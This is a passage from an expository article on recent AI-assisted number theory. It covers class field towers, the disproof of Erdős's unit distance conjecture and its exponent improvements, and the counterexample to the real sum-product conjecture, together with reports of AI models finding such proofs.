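A simplified version of the argument counts products of generators. Let a_k be the number of independent products of length k. Putting one more generator in front of each product of length k − 1 gives d·a_(k−1) products, and each of the m relations removes at most a_(k−2) of them. So

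a_k ≥ d·a_(k−1) − m·a_(k−2).

For d = 5 and m = 6, the resulting lower bounds are 1, 5, 19, 65, 211 and so on. They grow like 3^k, so the group must be infinite. With a seventh relation, the sequence begins 1, 5, 18, 55, 149, 360, 757, 1265, 1026, and the next term is negative, so the argument no longer rules out a finite group.

*Cutting towers of number fields* (Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2019) uses the same criterion in polynomial form. If the group is finite, with d generators and m relations, then 1 − dx + mx² is positive for every x between 0 and 1. With five generators and six relations, the polynomial equals −1/24 at x = 5/12, so the group is infinite.

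### Making a prime split

For the tower that ramifies only at 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, the number of generators equals the number of independent square roots we can adjoin to the rationals under the tower's restrictions. The roots √5, √13 and √17 qualify, but √3 doesn't, because 2 ramifies in Q(√3). For an odd number m without repeated prime factors, 2 is unramified in Q(√m) only if m leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Since 3, 7 and 11 leave remainder 3, they can enter only in pairs, as √21 and √33. The remaining pair gives nothing new, because √77 = √21·√33/3, so there are five generators.

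A theorem of Shafarevich limits the number of relations. In the version that Hajir and colleagues give, each of the six ramified primes contributes at most one relation, and a reciprocity law makes one of the six redundant, leaving at most five. With five generators, the tower is infinite if there are no more than 25/4 = 6.25 relations, so the condition is met with one relation to spare.

The proof uses that relation to make 101 split. Every prime q that doesn't ramify has a Frobenius element in G, a symmetry that acts like raising to the q-th power if one ignores multiples of a prime ideal above q. The prime splits completely exactly when this symmetry fixes every element of the field. In the Gaussian integers, for instance, i⁵ = i, so the Frobenius element of 5 is the identity and 5 splits. But i³ = −i, so the Frobenius element of 3 is complex conjugation, and 3 stays prime.

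We force 101 to split by adding the relation that its Frobenius element equals 1. The resulting smaller group is the Galois group of the largest part of the tower in which 101 splits completely.

This could go wrong if the Frobenius element were one of the generators, because the new relation would then remove that generator, and the remaining four allow only four relations. To avoid this, 101 must already split in the five quadratic fields, which means that 5, 13, 17, 21 and 33 must each be the remainder when some square is divided by 101. The squares 45², 35², 44², 18² and 29² leave these remainders, in that order. Also, 10² leaves remainder 100, which is the same as −1 modulo 101, so 101 continues to split when the proof adjoins i. It is the smallest prime that meets all six conditions.

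The group still has five generators and now has at most six relations. Since 6 is less than 6.25, it is infinite.

With ℓ ramified primes, at least one of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, there are ℓ − 1 generators, so one can force about ℓ²/4 primes to split. Hajir and colleagues showed that one can force infinitely many, which answered a question of Ihara. They use the fact that a relation of depth k, which involves only long products of generators, adds x^k to the polynomial instead of x². For the six primes above, before 101 is added, the polynomial is 1 − 5x + 5x², which equals −1/4 at x = ½. Forcing primes with Frobenius elements of depths 4, 5, 6 and so on to split adds at most 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/8 to this value, so it stays negative and the group stays infinite.

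An infinite tower without split primes is less useful. *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, uses one to disprove the stronger form of the conjecture. Its unit vectors come from algebraic integers, with no large denominator, in fields with both real and complex embeddings. Some coordinates of these integers can be very large, so the window has to grow with the degree, and the number of points grows faster than exponentially. The excess in the exponent is then only of order log log log n/log log n, which tends to 0. With a split prime and CM fields, a window of fixed size works in every degree.

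### The assembled proof

All the parts of the companion paper's proof are now in place. Let r = 510,510 be the bound on the root discriminant.

1. The tower provides totally real fields F of unbounded degree f in which 101 splits completely. Adjoining i to each gives a CM field K of degree 2f with root discriminant at most r.
2. In K, 101 has f conjugate pairs of prime ideals. With exponent k for each pair, the pigeonhole lemma produces at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f numbers of absolute value 1 with the common denominator D = 101^(2k).
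3. Dividing the ring of integers of K by D gives a lattice in C^f with separation length s = 1/D and sparseness at most v = r/2. With one split prime, the lattice lemma requires k + 1 to exceed 18r³/π, which is about 7.62 × 10^17.
4. Take the smallest such k. For each field K, some shift of the lattice has enough points in the window of radius 2, and projecting them to one coordinate gives the planar set.

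The constants r, k, D and s do not depend on f. As f grows, the number of points tends to infinity while the bound on the exponent stays fixed above 1, which proves the theorem.

### Where the exponent 1 + 6.24·10⁻³⁸ comes from

Alon and colleagues work out the exponent for this example as about 1 + 6.24·10⁻³⁸. The gain is

log(πu/(36v)) / log(36/s²), with u = (k + 1)/r².

The denominator is huge because D is. The number 101^(2k) has about 3 × 10^18 digits, and log(36/s²) is about 1.41 × 10^19. The size of the denominator accounts for only half of the 38 decimal places.

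The other half comes from choosing the smallest k that works. The fraction πu/(36v) equals k + 1 divided by 18r³/π. Since k + 1 is the next whole number above 18r³/π and exceeds it by 0.669, the fraction is only 1 + 8.8·10⁻¹⁹. Its logarithm is 8.8·10⁻¹⁹, and dividing that by 1.41·10¹⁹ gives 6.24·10⁻³⁸, an exponent that depends on the rounding difference of 0.669.

If k is instead c times as large, the numerator becomes log c and the denominator grows by a factor of c. The ratio (log c)/c is largest at c = e, about 2.718, which gives a gain of 1/(e × 1.41 × 10^19), or about 2.61 × 10^-20. This is about 4 × 10^17 times the previous gain, and nothing else in the proof has to change.

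With the original k, the lemma guarantees something interesting only when the degree is enormous. Its bound does not match a simple row of points until (1 + 8.8·10⁻¹⁹)^f is about 2, which means that f is about 7.9 × 10^17. The proof in the companion paper requires only some positive gain and does not optimize its size. Sawin had to change nearly every step to get an exponent of 1.014.

### How the model's own proof differed

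The model's original output, which OpenAI reproduces in its paper, has the same structure but builds its fields differently. It starts with ℓ primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, such as 7, 13 and 19. Each is the only ramified prime of some totally real cubic (degree 3) field. Combining these ℓ fields gives a field M of degree 3^ℓ. M contains another cubic field F, in which all ℓ primes ramify, and M is an unramified extension of F.

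In the smallest case, which uses the primes 7 and 13, F has degree 3 and discriminant 91², and M has degree 9 and discriminant 91^6, so both have root discriminant 91^(2/3), about 20.2. In general, M contributes at least ℓ − 1 generators to the Galois group of F's unramified tower, where every symmetry group has order a power of 3.

If the group has d generators, Shafarevich's theorem limits the number of relations to d plus a constant. The model then chose t = d²/100 rational primes (rounded down) and forced them all to split. Each has three prime factors in F, so making it split adds three relations. The total is about d + 3d²/100, which is below d²/4 when d is large, so the tower remains infinite.

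| | The model's proof | Alon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting field | A cubic field with ℓ ramified primes | The rationals |
| Order of the symmetry groups | Powers of 3 | Powers of 2 |
| Ramification in the tower | None above the cubic field | Only at 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 |
| Primes forced to split | At least about ℓ²/100 | One, 101 |
| Exponent k for each prime ideal | 1 | About 7.6 × 10^17 |
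| Relations for each split prime | 3 | 1 |

Because every prime ideal has exponent 1, the model's proof needs 2^t to exceed the constant H in the class number bound H^f. This holds for large enough ℓ, since log H grows like ℓ log ℓ while t grows at least like ℓ². The model's output takes ℓ to be large without estimating how large it must be. With the companion paper's class number bound, a rough estimate is that ℓ must be about 1,800, with more than 30,000 split primes.

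Alon and colleagues call this balance "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect, since the theorem of Hajir and colleagues provides any number of split primes without further ramification. Sawin suggested using a single prime with a large exponent, which removed the need for many primes. He credits Victor Wang with the idea of changing from 3-power to 2-power towers. With 2-power towers, one can start from the rationals and use square roots, which are easier to handle than cubic fields.

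According to the companion paper, it is unclear why the model used 3-power towers, but the original output gives a reason in passing: "this avoids all dyadic infinite-prime issues". Complex conjugation is a symmetry of order 2, and a group of 3-power order has no element of order 2. A 3-power tower over a totally real field therefore stays totally real automatically, whereas in a 2-power tower this is an extra condition. In the companion paper's example, that condition excludes square roots of negative numbers such as √−3, which reduces the number of generators from six to five.

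The model didn't present the tower as new. Its output begins with "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument", and OpenAI's paper traces the construction to earlier work by Hajir and Maire. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite class field towers to construct error-correcting codes, and Litsyn and Tsfasman had used them to pack spheres in high dimensions. Those problems inherently involve growing dimension, but the model applied the towers to the unit distance problem, where the dimension is always two.

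## How large the exponent can be made

Alon and colleagues prioritized a short proof over a good exponent, so the exponent in their example, 1 + 6.24·10⁻³⁸, is very close to 1. On the day of the announcement, 20 May 2026, Sawin published a version that keeps the strategy but tightens every step. It gives arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^1.014114/C unit distances, where C is a constant. Sawin's paper is about as long as OpenAI's original write-up, and the tighter steps are rarely much more complicated than the ones they replace.

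To see what each change saves, write the gain in the exponent as a fraction:

δ = log(neighbours per point) / log(number of points).

Both logarithms grow in proportion to f, the degree of the totally real field F. Sawin divides both by 2f, the number of real dimensions of C^f, to get constants. Raising the numerator or lowering the denominator increases the exponent.

### What Sawin changed

The companion paper's lattice is the ring of integers divided by a number D large enough to serve as a denominator for every special vector. Most points in that lattice are there only because D is large, and they all count towards n. Sawin instead uses an ideal of the field, possibly divided by a number, and this lattice can be much coarser.

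The Gaussian integers and the prime 5 show the difference. The vectors 1 and (3 + 4i)/5 both lie in the lattice of Gaussian integers divided by 2 − i, a tilted square grid with 5 points per unit of area. Dividing the Gaussian integers by 5 gives 25 points per unit of area. The companion paper's recipe also squares (3 + 4i)/5, so it has to divide by 25, which gives 625. The logarithms of 5, 25 and 625 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. The same ratio holds in higher degrees: for a completely split prime p with exponent k, the cost per complex coordinate falls from 4k log p to k log p. (Erdős's shrunken grid was already the coarse kind.)

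The choice of exponents also matters. The model's proof uses exponent 1 and the companion paper uses an enormous one, while Sawin uses moderate powers of many primes. Raising the exponent of a conjugate pair from k − 1 to k increases the number of choices from k to k + 1. Going from exponent 0 to 1 therefore doubles the choices, but going from 49 to 50 adds only 2%, even though both steps require the same increase in points.

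Sawin also builds the fields differently. The set T of odd primes that may ramify consists of the 13 primes from 3 to 43, whose product is m = 6,541,380,665,835,015. In the companion paper's kind of tower, each of these primes could contribute a factor of almost its full size to the root discriminant, so the bound would be m, or 2m (about 1.3 × 10^16) after adjoining i. Sawin instead starts from the quadratic field Q(√m) and allows only extensions that are unramified over it, which keeps the root discriminant r at 2√m, about 1.6 × 10^8.

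Adjoining i no longer increases r. Since F contains √m, adjoining i has the same effect as adjoining √(−m). Seven of the 13 primes in T leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Because seven is odd, −m leaves remainder 1, so the prime 2 doesn't ramify any further. This makes the root discriminant smaller, but the bound on the number of relations in the Galois group rises by two.

A smaller r also means fewer ideal classes, and Sawin improves the bound on their number as well. The companion paper allows for r^(2f) classes. Sawin's sorting needs at most 2^(f+1) times the relative class number, and a theorem of Stéphane Louboutin bounds the relative class number by

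(e/(4π) · √r · log r)^f,

up to a factor that doesn't depend on f. With r = 1.6 × 10^8, the number of pigeonholes per complex coordinate is about 104,000. The older bound would give r², or 2.6 × 10^16.

The last change is to the primes that supply the special vectors. In the companion paper, 101 had to split completely in every field of the tower. Primes that split completely become very rare as T grows. With 13 primes in T, only about one prime in 2^13 = 8,192 splits completely even in the field generated by their square roots. Sawin allows the prime ideals above p to have norm p² as well as p. If p doesn't ramify and its ideals have norm p², there are half as many of them, so the same exponent k contributes half as much to the numerator but adds just as many points. However, Sawin can then use primes as small as 47, because they don't have to split completely.

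This also makes it easier to keep the tower infinite. To limit the norms to p², it is enough to set the square of p's Frobenius element, rather than the element itself, equal to 1. In a field generated by square roots, applying any symmetry twice gives the identity, so the square is already trivial there and the new relation removes no generators.

The last condition is that the ideals above p must split when the proof adjoins i. They do if p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, or if p stays prime in Q(√q) for some q in T. In the second case, for odd p, the remainders modulo an ideal above p include a square root of −1. For example, −1 has no square root modulo 3, but it has one in the field with nine elements.

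### The primes and the final division

With 13 primes in T, the Galois group over Q(√m) has at least 12 generators. If there are exactly 12, the Golod–Shafarevich criterion allows 12²/4 = 36 relations, and 14 of these are already taken. Each prime that supplies special vectors uses one of the remaining 22, or two if it splits in Q(√m). (More generators would only leave more room.) Sawin therefore chooses 22 primes that don't split there:

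- the ten smallest primes, 2 to 29, which ramify in Q(√m);
- 47, 71, 79, 97, 101, 107, 109, 139, 151, 163, 167 and 179, the first twelve that are inert, meaning that they stay prime in Q(√m).

The exponents k follow from comparing gains with costs. For an inert prime p, raising the exponent from k − 1 to k adds ¼ log(1 + 1/k) to the numerator and ½ log p to the denominator. This improves the fraction as long as the ratio of the two is greater than δ, which gives

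k ≤ 1/(p^(2δ) − 1).

For ramified primes both amounts are half as large, so the condition is the same. Sawin writes 1/t for 2δ and chose t = 35.5 after trying a few values. Rounding down gives k = 50 for the prime 2, 31 for 3, 8 for 47 and 6 for 179. A larger window loses fewer pairs at its edge but contains more points, and the same comparison gives its radius, R = 2t + 1 = 72.

Evaluating the parts of Sawin's formula separately shows where the two final numbers come from (entries are rounded):

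| | Contribution to the numerator | Contribution to the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ramified primes | 3.571 | 83.481 |
| Twelve inert primes | 6.101 | 186.605 |
| Pigeonholes | −5.776 | 0 |
| Window with R = 72 | −0.014 | 4.970 |
| Total | 3.882 | 275.055 |

Dividing 3.8822 by 275.055 gives δ = 0.014114. The pigeonhole term cancels more than half of the primes' contribution to the numerator. With the companion paper's class number bound, the pigeonhole term would be −18.9, and this choice of primes would give no gain.

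### Later lower bounds

Sawin wrote that the parameters were probably far from the best and suggested searching for others. People began searching within a day, often with AI. *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026), a blog post dated 21 May, reports an exponent of 1.03172 found with GPT-5.5 Pro. On the same day, the user mlewko posted 1.03184 on the erdosproblems.com forum, also found with GPT-5.5 Pro. Most of the later improvements came from a discussion on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a page in Terence Tao's online tables of constants, lists them.

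The early improvements came mainly from enlarging T. If T has t primes, the criterion allows (t − 1)²/4 − t − 1 primes that don't split in the quadratic field, which is 22 for t = 13 and 1,021 for t = 67. The logarithm of the root discriminant grows much more slowly, roughly like t log t, so at first the benefit of the extra primes outweighs the effect of the extra pigeonholes. Eventually the added primes become so large that they contribute too many points to justify the gain.

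In *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, Michael Emmerich tested how much the exponent could be raised without changing T. His program recomputed Sawin's fraction and searched for better values of the other parameters. A greedy method reached 1.01517. It replaced the ramified primes 5 through 29 with inert primes up to 263, which makes sense because a ramified prime uses as many relations as an inert one but contributes half as much to the numerator for the same k. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutates and recombines good solutions, then reached 1.01526 in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. Emmerich and Cordella later used the same program with 67 primes in T and got 1.031.

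| Date in 2026 | Found by | Exponent | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Sawin | 1.014114 | 13 primes in T, 22 in the count |
| 21 May | *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* | 1.03172 | Better parameters |
| 21 May | mlewko | 1.03184 | 74 primes in T, 1,082 in the count |
| 21 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03188 | Two primes in T exchanged |
| 22 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03190 | Three more exchanged |
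| 22 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03335 | A refined Golod–Shafarevich argument |
| 22 May | Naslund | 1.03447 | Sharper estimates for classes and windows |
| About 24 May | Naslund | 1.03467 | Corrected optimisation, 48 primes in T |
| 25 May | Tseng | 1.03159 | Holds for every large n |
| 25 May | spiderduckpig | 1.03466 | A reproducible choice of parameters |
| About 25 May | Naslund | 1.03583 | A better count of points, 39 primes in T |
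| 6 June | Emmerich and Cordella | 1.031 | 67 primes in T |
| June | MathOverflow discussion | Above 1.036 | Further refinements |

Anyone can check a new choice of primes by putting it into Sawin's formula, but some of the larger gains required changes to the proof. The MathOverflow user spiderduckpig refined the criterion that keeps the tower infinite by weighting the generators and relations, which Sawin's version only counts. Naslund, working with GPT-5.5 Pro, combined this with a sharper bound on the class number, a closer estimate of how much shifted windows overlap, and a smaller set of pigeonholes.

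Naslund's late May improvement replaced the very loose packing bound on the number of lattice points in a window. In Sawin's example, that bound exceeds the average number of points by a factor of 2r/π, or about 100 million, for every complex coordinate. Using the average instead would lower the denominator by about 9.2 and raise δ from 0.0141 to 0.0146. The gain is modest because the factor affects the denominator only through its logarithm.

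The record appears to be just above 1.036, a June figure that Emmerich reports from the MathOverflow discussion. Tao's early July post on *What's new* still gives 1.03583 as the best lower bound. OpenAI's 6 October announcement of a large batch of results, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, doesn't mention the unit distance problem, although the results themselves are in a separate online repository.

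In September, *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) described an attempt to rediscover the construction from scratch. Its system of many cooperating AI agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it produced a 22-page draft that had the same main structure as OpenAI's proof and was meant to prove an explicit exponent above 1.

Raising the exponent from 1.014 to 1.036 lets the new sets overtake the grid with far fewer points. With c = 1 in the grid's formula, as in the earlier comparison, the number of points needed drops from one with 4.6 × 10^30 digits to one with about 5 × 10^11 digits. The exponent is also closer to the upper bound of 4/3, which corresponds to δ = 1/3. That is about 24 times Sawin's δ and about nine times the June value.

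### The limit of 1.243

Sawin also asked how large an exponent this form of the argument could give with the best fields imaginable. In that case, the relative class number would be 1, so sorting by ideal class would lose nothing, and every small prime p would split completely in F, with all its factors splitting again in K. A prime with exponent k would then contribute ½ log(k + 1) to the numerator and ½k log p to the denominator.

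Even in such a field, a single factor of 2 gives no net gain in the numerator. It adds ½ log 2 to both the numerator and the denominator, but Sawin's sorting allows for about 2^f pigeonholes even with class number 1, because the units of F also have to match. This subtracts ½ log 2 from the numerator. The window subtracts a little more and adds log(2R) to the denominator. Without these adjustments, the ratio would be 1 and the exponent would be 2, well above the proved limit of 4/3. To outweigh them, the construction needs higher powers and larger primes, which add less to the numerator relative to what they add to the denominator.

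The best compromise uses the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 with exponents 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a window of radius about 5.1. The ratio is then 2.961/12.187, or about 0.243. Including the next prime, 19, would lower it, because the first factor of 19 would add ½ log 2 to the numerator and ½ log 19 to the denominator, and the ratio of these is only 0.235. Sawin proves that no choice of field, primes, exponents and window can give a ratio above 1/4.116, so the exponent from this construction is at most 1.24295.

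This limit is less than 4/3, so better fields and parameters alone cannot bring this form of the argument up to the known upper bound. Other constructions might do better, so the true exponent could still be 4/3. Sawin's proof of the limit also takes the paper's lattice count and pigeonhole lemma as given. Naslund changed both, so the proof doesn't cover the newer versions as it stands.

The real limit for Sawin's version is probably lower, since the imagined fields are better than real ones are likely to be. By the argument of Ellenberg and Venkatesh described earlier, a field with many prime ideals of small norm should also have many ideal classes. Using this to prove a tighter limit requires lower bounds on relative class numbers, which are hard to prove because nobody has ruled out Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros of certain functions in number theory that would make some class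 numbers unusually small. Sawin suggests the problem may be easier for fields with many small split primes, which are the only fields that matter here.

### Which numbers of points

Sawin's theorem, like the model's, covers arbitrarily large n but not every n. Thomas Bloom asked how common the suitable values are, and to answer him Sawin first considers the degrees of the fields. For some fixed number X, a field F of degree f gives a set of at most X^f points, with an average of at least X^(δf)/C neighbours per point. The degree can be any sufficiently large power of 2, because the elements of a larger field from the tower that a suitable symmetry of order 2 leaves fixed form a field of half the degree with the same properties.

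With Sawin's parameters, X is about 10^239 and the smallest possible degree is 2^13 = 8,192, so the bound X^f has about two million digits. Doubling the degree squares the bound, so the next bounds have about four million digits, eight million and so on.

From this one can get a result for every large n by using several copies of one set:

1. Take the largest permitted f for which X^f is at most n. Since doubling f would give a bound greater than n, X^(2f) > n, and therefore X^f > √n.
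2. The field of degree f gives a set of m points, where m is at most n. Each point has on average at least X^(δf)/C neighbours, which is more than n^(δ/2)/C.
3. Place as many separate copies of this set in the plane as n allows, far apart from each other. The copies contain more than half of the n points, and the leftover points can go anywhere else.
4. Each unit distance belongs to two points, so there are more than ½ · (n/2) · n^(δ/2)/C = n^(1+δ/2)/(4C) unit distances.

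The exponent is therefore at least about 1 + δ/2 for every large n, or 1.007 with Sawin's δ. In the chain of thought published by OpenAI, the model had considered using separate copies to improve the grid, but rejected them because "This dilutes rather than amplifies." Copying dilutes the gain here too, by up to half of δ, but the remaining gain is at least a fixed positive number, which is enough to contradict the conjecture at every large n.

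Sawin keeps the full exponent 1 + δ but covers fewer values of n. Deleting up to half the points of a set at random leaves enough unit distances, so a set of m points contains suitable subsets of every size from about m/2 to m. Sawin shows that m isn't too small by using the upper bound of Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter, which implies that m points have on average at most a constant times m^(1/3) neighbours each. The points in the set constructed for a given N have on average at least N^(δ/2)/C neighbours each, so m must be at least a constant times N^(3δ/2). The full exponent therefore holds for at least about N^0.021 of the values of n up to N.

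Tseng's result of 25 May gives the exponent 1.03158935 for all sufficiently large n without halving δ, and comes with data and code for reproducing the calculation. The constant in front is tiny. It equals 1/(128P), where P is the product of the first 89 odd primes.

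## The sum-product conjecture for real numbers

The best-known result to follow from the disproof came a week later, on 27 May 2026. *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (Bloom, Sawin and colleagues, 2026) used number fields of growing degree to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, this one about addition and multiplication. Thomas Bloom and Will Sawin, who had both contributed to the companion paper on unit distances, wrote it with Carl Schildkraut and Dmitrii Zhelezov.

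### Few sums or few products

Let A be a finite set of numbers, and let |A| be its size. The sumset A + A consists of all sums of two members of A, and the product set AA consists of all products of two members. A member may be paired with itself, so if A has ten members, they form 55 pairs, and neither the sumset nor the product set can have more than 55 elements.

Adding two numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 19 different sums, from 2 to 20, but multiplying them gives 42 different products. The first ten powers of 2, from 1 to 512, have only 19 different products, the powers from 2⁰ to 2¹⁸, but all 55 of their sums are different, because the binary digits of a sum determine which two powers were added.

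The sum-product conjecture says that no large set can have few sums and few products at once. More precisely, for every finite set A, the larger of |A + A| and |AA| is at least |A|^(2−o(1)). Erdős published the conjecture in 1976 and wrote that he had first made it 18 months earlier. It is often also named after Endre Szemerédi, because he and Erdős proved the first results. Erdős asked the question for whole numbers, real numbers and complex numbers, but he cared most about whole numbers. Partial results have been used in harmonic analysis and in the study of expander graphs (sparse but well-connected networks), according to the announcement of Schildkraut's 28 May talk on the disproof (Stanford Mathematics, 2026).

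The o(1) is necessary, as it is in the unit distance conjecture. According to the online table *Sum-product exponent for the reals*, Erdős and Szemerédi found sets A of whole numbers for which both counts are at most |A|^(2−c/log log |A|). The term c/log log |A| tends to 0 as |A| grows, as does the excess over 1 in the square grid's exponent.

### What holds for every set

Erdős and Szemerédi proved that at least one of the two sets has more than |A|^(1+δ) elements for some fixed positive δ, as Bourgain and Chang recount in *Sum-Product Theorems in Algebraic Number Fields*. In 1997 György Elekes raised the exponent to 5/4 with a short argument based on the Szemerédi–Trotter theorem, a result on points and lines that also inspired the upper bound for unit distances.

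Leave 0 out of A, and for every a and b in A draw the line y = a(x − b). It passes through the point (b + c, ac) for every c in A. The first coordinate of this point is a sum and the second is a product, so all these points lie in a grid with |A + A| columns and |AA| rows. There are |A|² lines with at least |A| grid points on each, which makes at least |A|³ incidences. The theorem allows at most a constant times (pℓ)^(2/3) + p + ℓ incidences between p points and ℓ lines. The first term is the one that matters here, and it gives

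|A|³ ≤ C · (|A + A| · |AA| · |A|²)^(2/3).

Solving for the product of the two sizes gives |A + A| · |AA| ≥ c|A|^(5/2), so the larger of |A + A| and |AA| is at least of order |A|^(5/4).

József Solymosi raised the exponent to 4/3 in 2009 by proving that |A + A|² · |AA| is at least |A|^(4−o(1)). Progress since then has been very slow. Adam Cushman set a record of about 1.3356 in late 2025, and *A Refined Sum-Product Estimate via Higher Energies* (Zhang, Wang and Zeng, 2026) increased it to 135/101, about 1.3366, in September 2026. Most of the proofs use geometry and combinatorics but no number theory, so they apply to both real numbers and whole numbers.

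### Combining a geometric progression with an interval

The counterexample builds on an older construction by Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley. They multiply every member of a short geometric progression G by every member of an interval P to get the set A = GP.

For instance, let G be the eight powers of 2 from 1 to 128, and let P be the whole numbers from 1000 to 1999. The eight multiples of P don't overlap, so A has 8,000 members, which form about 32 million pairs. Every sum is a whole number no larger than 2 · 128 · 1999 = 511,744, so there are far fewer sums than pairs. A product of two members of A is one of 15 powers of 2 times a product of two members of P. The members of P form 500,500 pairs, so there are at most 15 · 500,500, or about 7.5 million, products.

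Both counts are well below 32 million. Saving more on the products requires more powers of 2 in G, but each additional power doubles the range of the sums. With 16 powers, the sums can reach 131 million, more than the 128 million pairs. P needs roughly 2^k members to make room for k powers, so the saving grows only like the logarithm of |A|, whereas a counterexample needs a saving of a fixed power of |A|.

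A constant factor would be enough if A could consist of lists of numbers, added and multiplied place by place, as in the trick that Bloom compared with the unit distance proof. The 10^d lists of d whole numbers from 1 to 10 have 19^d sums and 42^d products, which gives an exponent of about 1.62 for every d. But the conjecture is about single numbers, and there is no way to turn different lists into different real numbers that preserves both addition and multiplication. When d = 2, for example, the differences of these lists include (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose product is (0, 0), but the product of two nonzero real numbers is never 0.

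Number fields again offer a way around this, because an element of a field of degree d behaves like a list of d coordinates, but the first coordinate alone determines it.

### The counterexample

The construction uses totally real fields of growing degree d whose root discriminants stay below a fixed bound. Jacques Martinet first obtained such fields from class field towers. Because all d embeddings of each field are real, its integers form a lattice in d-dimensional real space.

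A box in this lattice replaces the interval. For a large whole number X and a small fixed ε, let P be the set of integers of the field whose coordinates all lie within εX of X. Then P has X^d members, up to a constant factor in each dimension.

Units replace the powers of 2. A unit is an integer of the field whose reciprocal is also an integer of the field. The product of a unit's coordinates is always 1 or −1, so the logarithms of their absolute values add up to 0. Each unit gives one such list of logarithms, and Dirichlet proved that these lists form a lattice with d − 1 dimensions. Let G be the set of units whose logarithms all lie between −Y and Y.

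In Q(√2), the units are the powers of 1 + √2 and their negatives. The logarithms for (1 + √2)^k are about 0.88k and −0.88k, so with Y = 3 the exponent k can go from −3 to 3, which gives 14 units. Multiplying two of them adds their exponents, so the products have exponents from −6 to 6, and there are only 26 of them. In general, products of two members of G have logarithms between −2Y and 2Y, and |GG| is at most C^d|G| for some constant C.

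In a field of high degree, G is much larger than a geometric progression in the same range. It has about Y^(d−1) members, again up to a constant in each dimension. The regulator determines this constant for the lattice of units, as the discriminant does for the lattice of integers. Bloom and colleagues show that the regulator is at most the discriminant, so bounding the discriminant controls both lattices.

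Now let A = GP. Different choices of u in G and p in P have to give different products, or A could be too small. Suppose that u₁p₁ = u₂p₂. Then p₁/p₂ = u₂/u₁ is a unit, and all its coordinates are close to 1. The next step shows that a unit v whose coordinates all have absolute values between 0.618 and 1.618 must be 1 or −1. The number

(v − 1/v)²

is an integer of the field, and each of its coordinates is at least 0 and less than 1. If it weren't 0, the product of its coordinates would lie strictly between 0 and 1, but that product has to be a whole number. So v = 1/v, and v is 1 or −1. Since p₁/p₂ has positive coordinates, it is 1, and the two choices were the same.

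The table gives the size of each set per dimension, which is the dth root of its size. It leaves out constants that don't depend on X, Y or d.

| Set | Size per dimension |
|---|---|
| Units G | Y |
| Box P | X |
| A = GP | XY |
| Pairs of members of A | X²Y² |
| Sums A + A | At most Xe^Y |
| Products AA | At most X²Y |

The bound on sums holds because a unit in G enlarges a coordinate by a factor of at most e^Y, so all sums are lattice points in a box with sides of order Xe^Y. The bound on products holds because each product is a member of GG times a product of two members of P. The first factor has about Y possibilities per dimension, and the second has at most X².

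There are fewer products than pairs by a factor of Y per dimension, and fewer sums than pairs by a factor of XY²/e^Y. We first choose Y large enough to outweigh the constants, and then X large enough to outweigh e^Y. Both numbers then stay fixed while d grows. If each saving is at least a factor of 2 per dimension and A has at most B^d members, the total saving is at least

2^d = (B^d)^(log 2/log B) ≥ |A|^(log 2/log B).

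Replacing each element of A with its first coordinate gives a set of real numbers without changing |A|, |A + A| or |AA|. So, for some fixed c > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets A of real numbers for which |A + A| and |AA| are both at most |A|^(2−c).

A larger X makes the sumset even smaller. For every ε between 0 and 1, there are sets with |A + A| ≤ |A|^(1+ε) and |AA| ≤ |A|^(2−cε). By Solymosi's inequality, such a set has at least |A|^(2−2ε−o(1)) products, so only the constant in front of ε can be improved.

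The paper gives a rough value of c = 0.00000087. Its fields have root discriminants of up to 857.57, and with the constants included, the bound on products is about (419,531/Y)^d · |A|², which is smaller than |A|² only when Y exceeds 419,531. The paper takes Y = 1,140,402, which makes the bound smaller than |A|² by a factor of e per dimension. It takes X to be e^Y rounded down, a number with about 495,000 digits. The logarithm of |A| is then about 1,140,406 per dimension, and the reciprocal of this gives c.

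### What came from the unit distance proof

Both proofs use number fields whose degree grows while the root discriminant stays bounded. They limit the size of every coordinate and keep only one at the end.

In the multiplicative part, the unit distance proof needs split primes and ideal classes because the only integers of a field with absolute value 1 under every embedding are roots of unity, which are far too few. The sum-product construction only needs numbers of limited size whose products don't spread out too much, and units meet this requirement. An earlier version of the argument also used fields with small split primes, and its authors were surprised to find these primes unnecessary.

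The authors write that OpenAI's counterexample inspired them to try number fields of large degree. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, but they wrote the whole paper themselves and found all of the proof except the short argument about units close to 1. The model suggested that argument in place of a more complicated theorem by Andrzej Schinzel.

AI systems soon found proofs too. Levent Alpöge announced that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved the theorem autonomously. Its proof, *A Counterexample to the Erdős–Szemerédi n^(2−ε) Sum–Product Bound over R*, also multiplies a box of integers by units, and saves 10⁻⁵ in the exponent. Sébastien Bubeck published a proof by GPT-5.5 Pro, but that model had been given the unit distance proof and told to use the same approach.

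In July, Huang (2026) reported a more controlled test in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*. Huang prompted the model for a plan, then a proof, then a critical review, without web access. It produced a correct proof in seven of eight trials and identified the remaining gap in the eighth. The model version dated from 23 April, before either disproof was public, but the prompt gave it a substantial hint by stating the theorem and saying that mathematicians had accepted it. Huang suggests that for an open question, one could attempt both a proof and a disproof for about twice the cost. That seems plausible, but the experiment didn't test how the model behaves when half of its attempts try to prove a false statement.

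Two of the seven proofs avoid units altogether. They choose a small positive number q and let A consist of all integers of the field whose coordinates y₁, …, y_d satisfy

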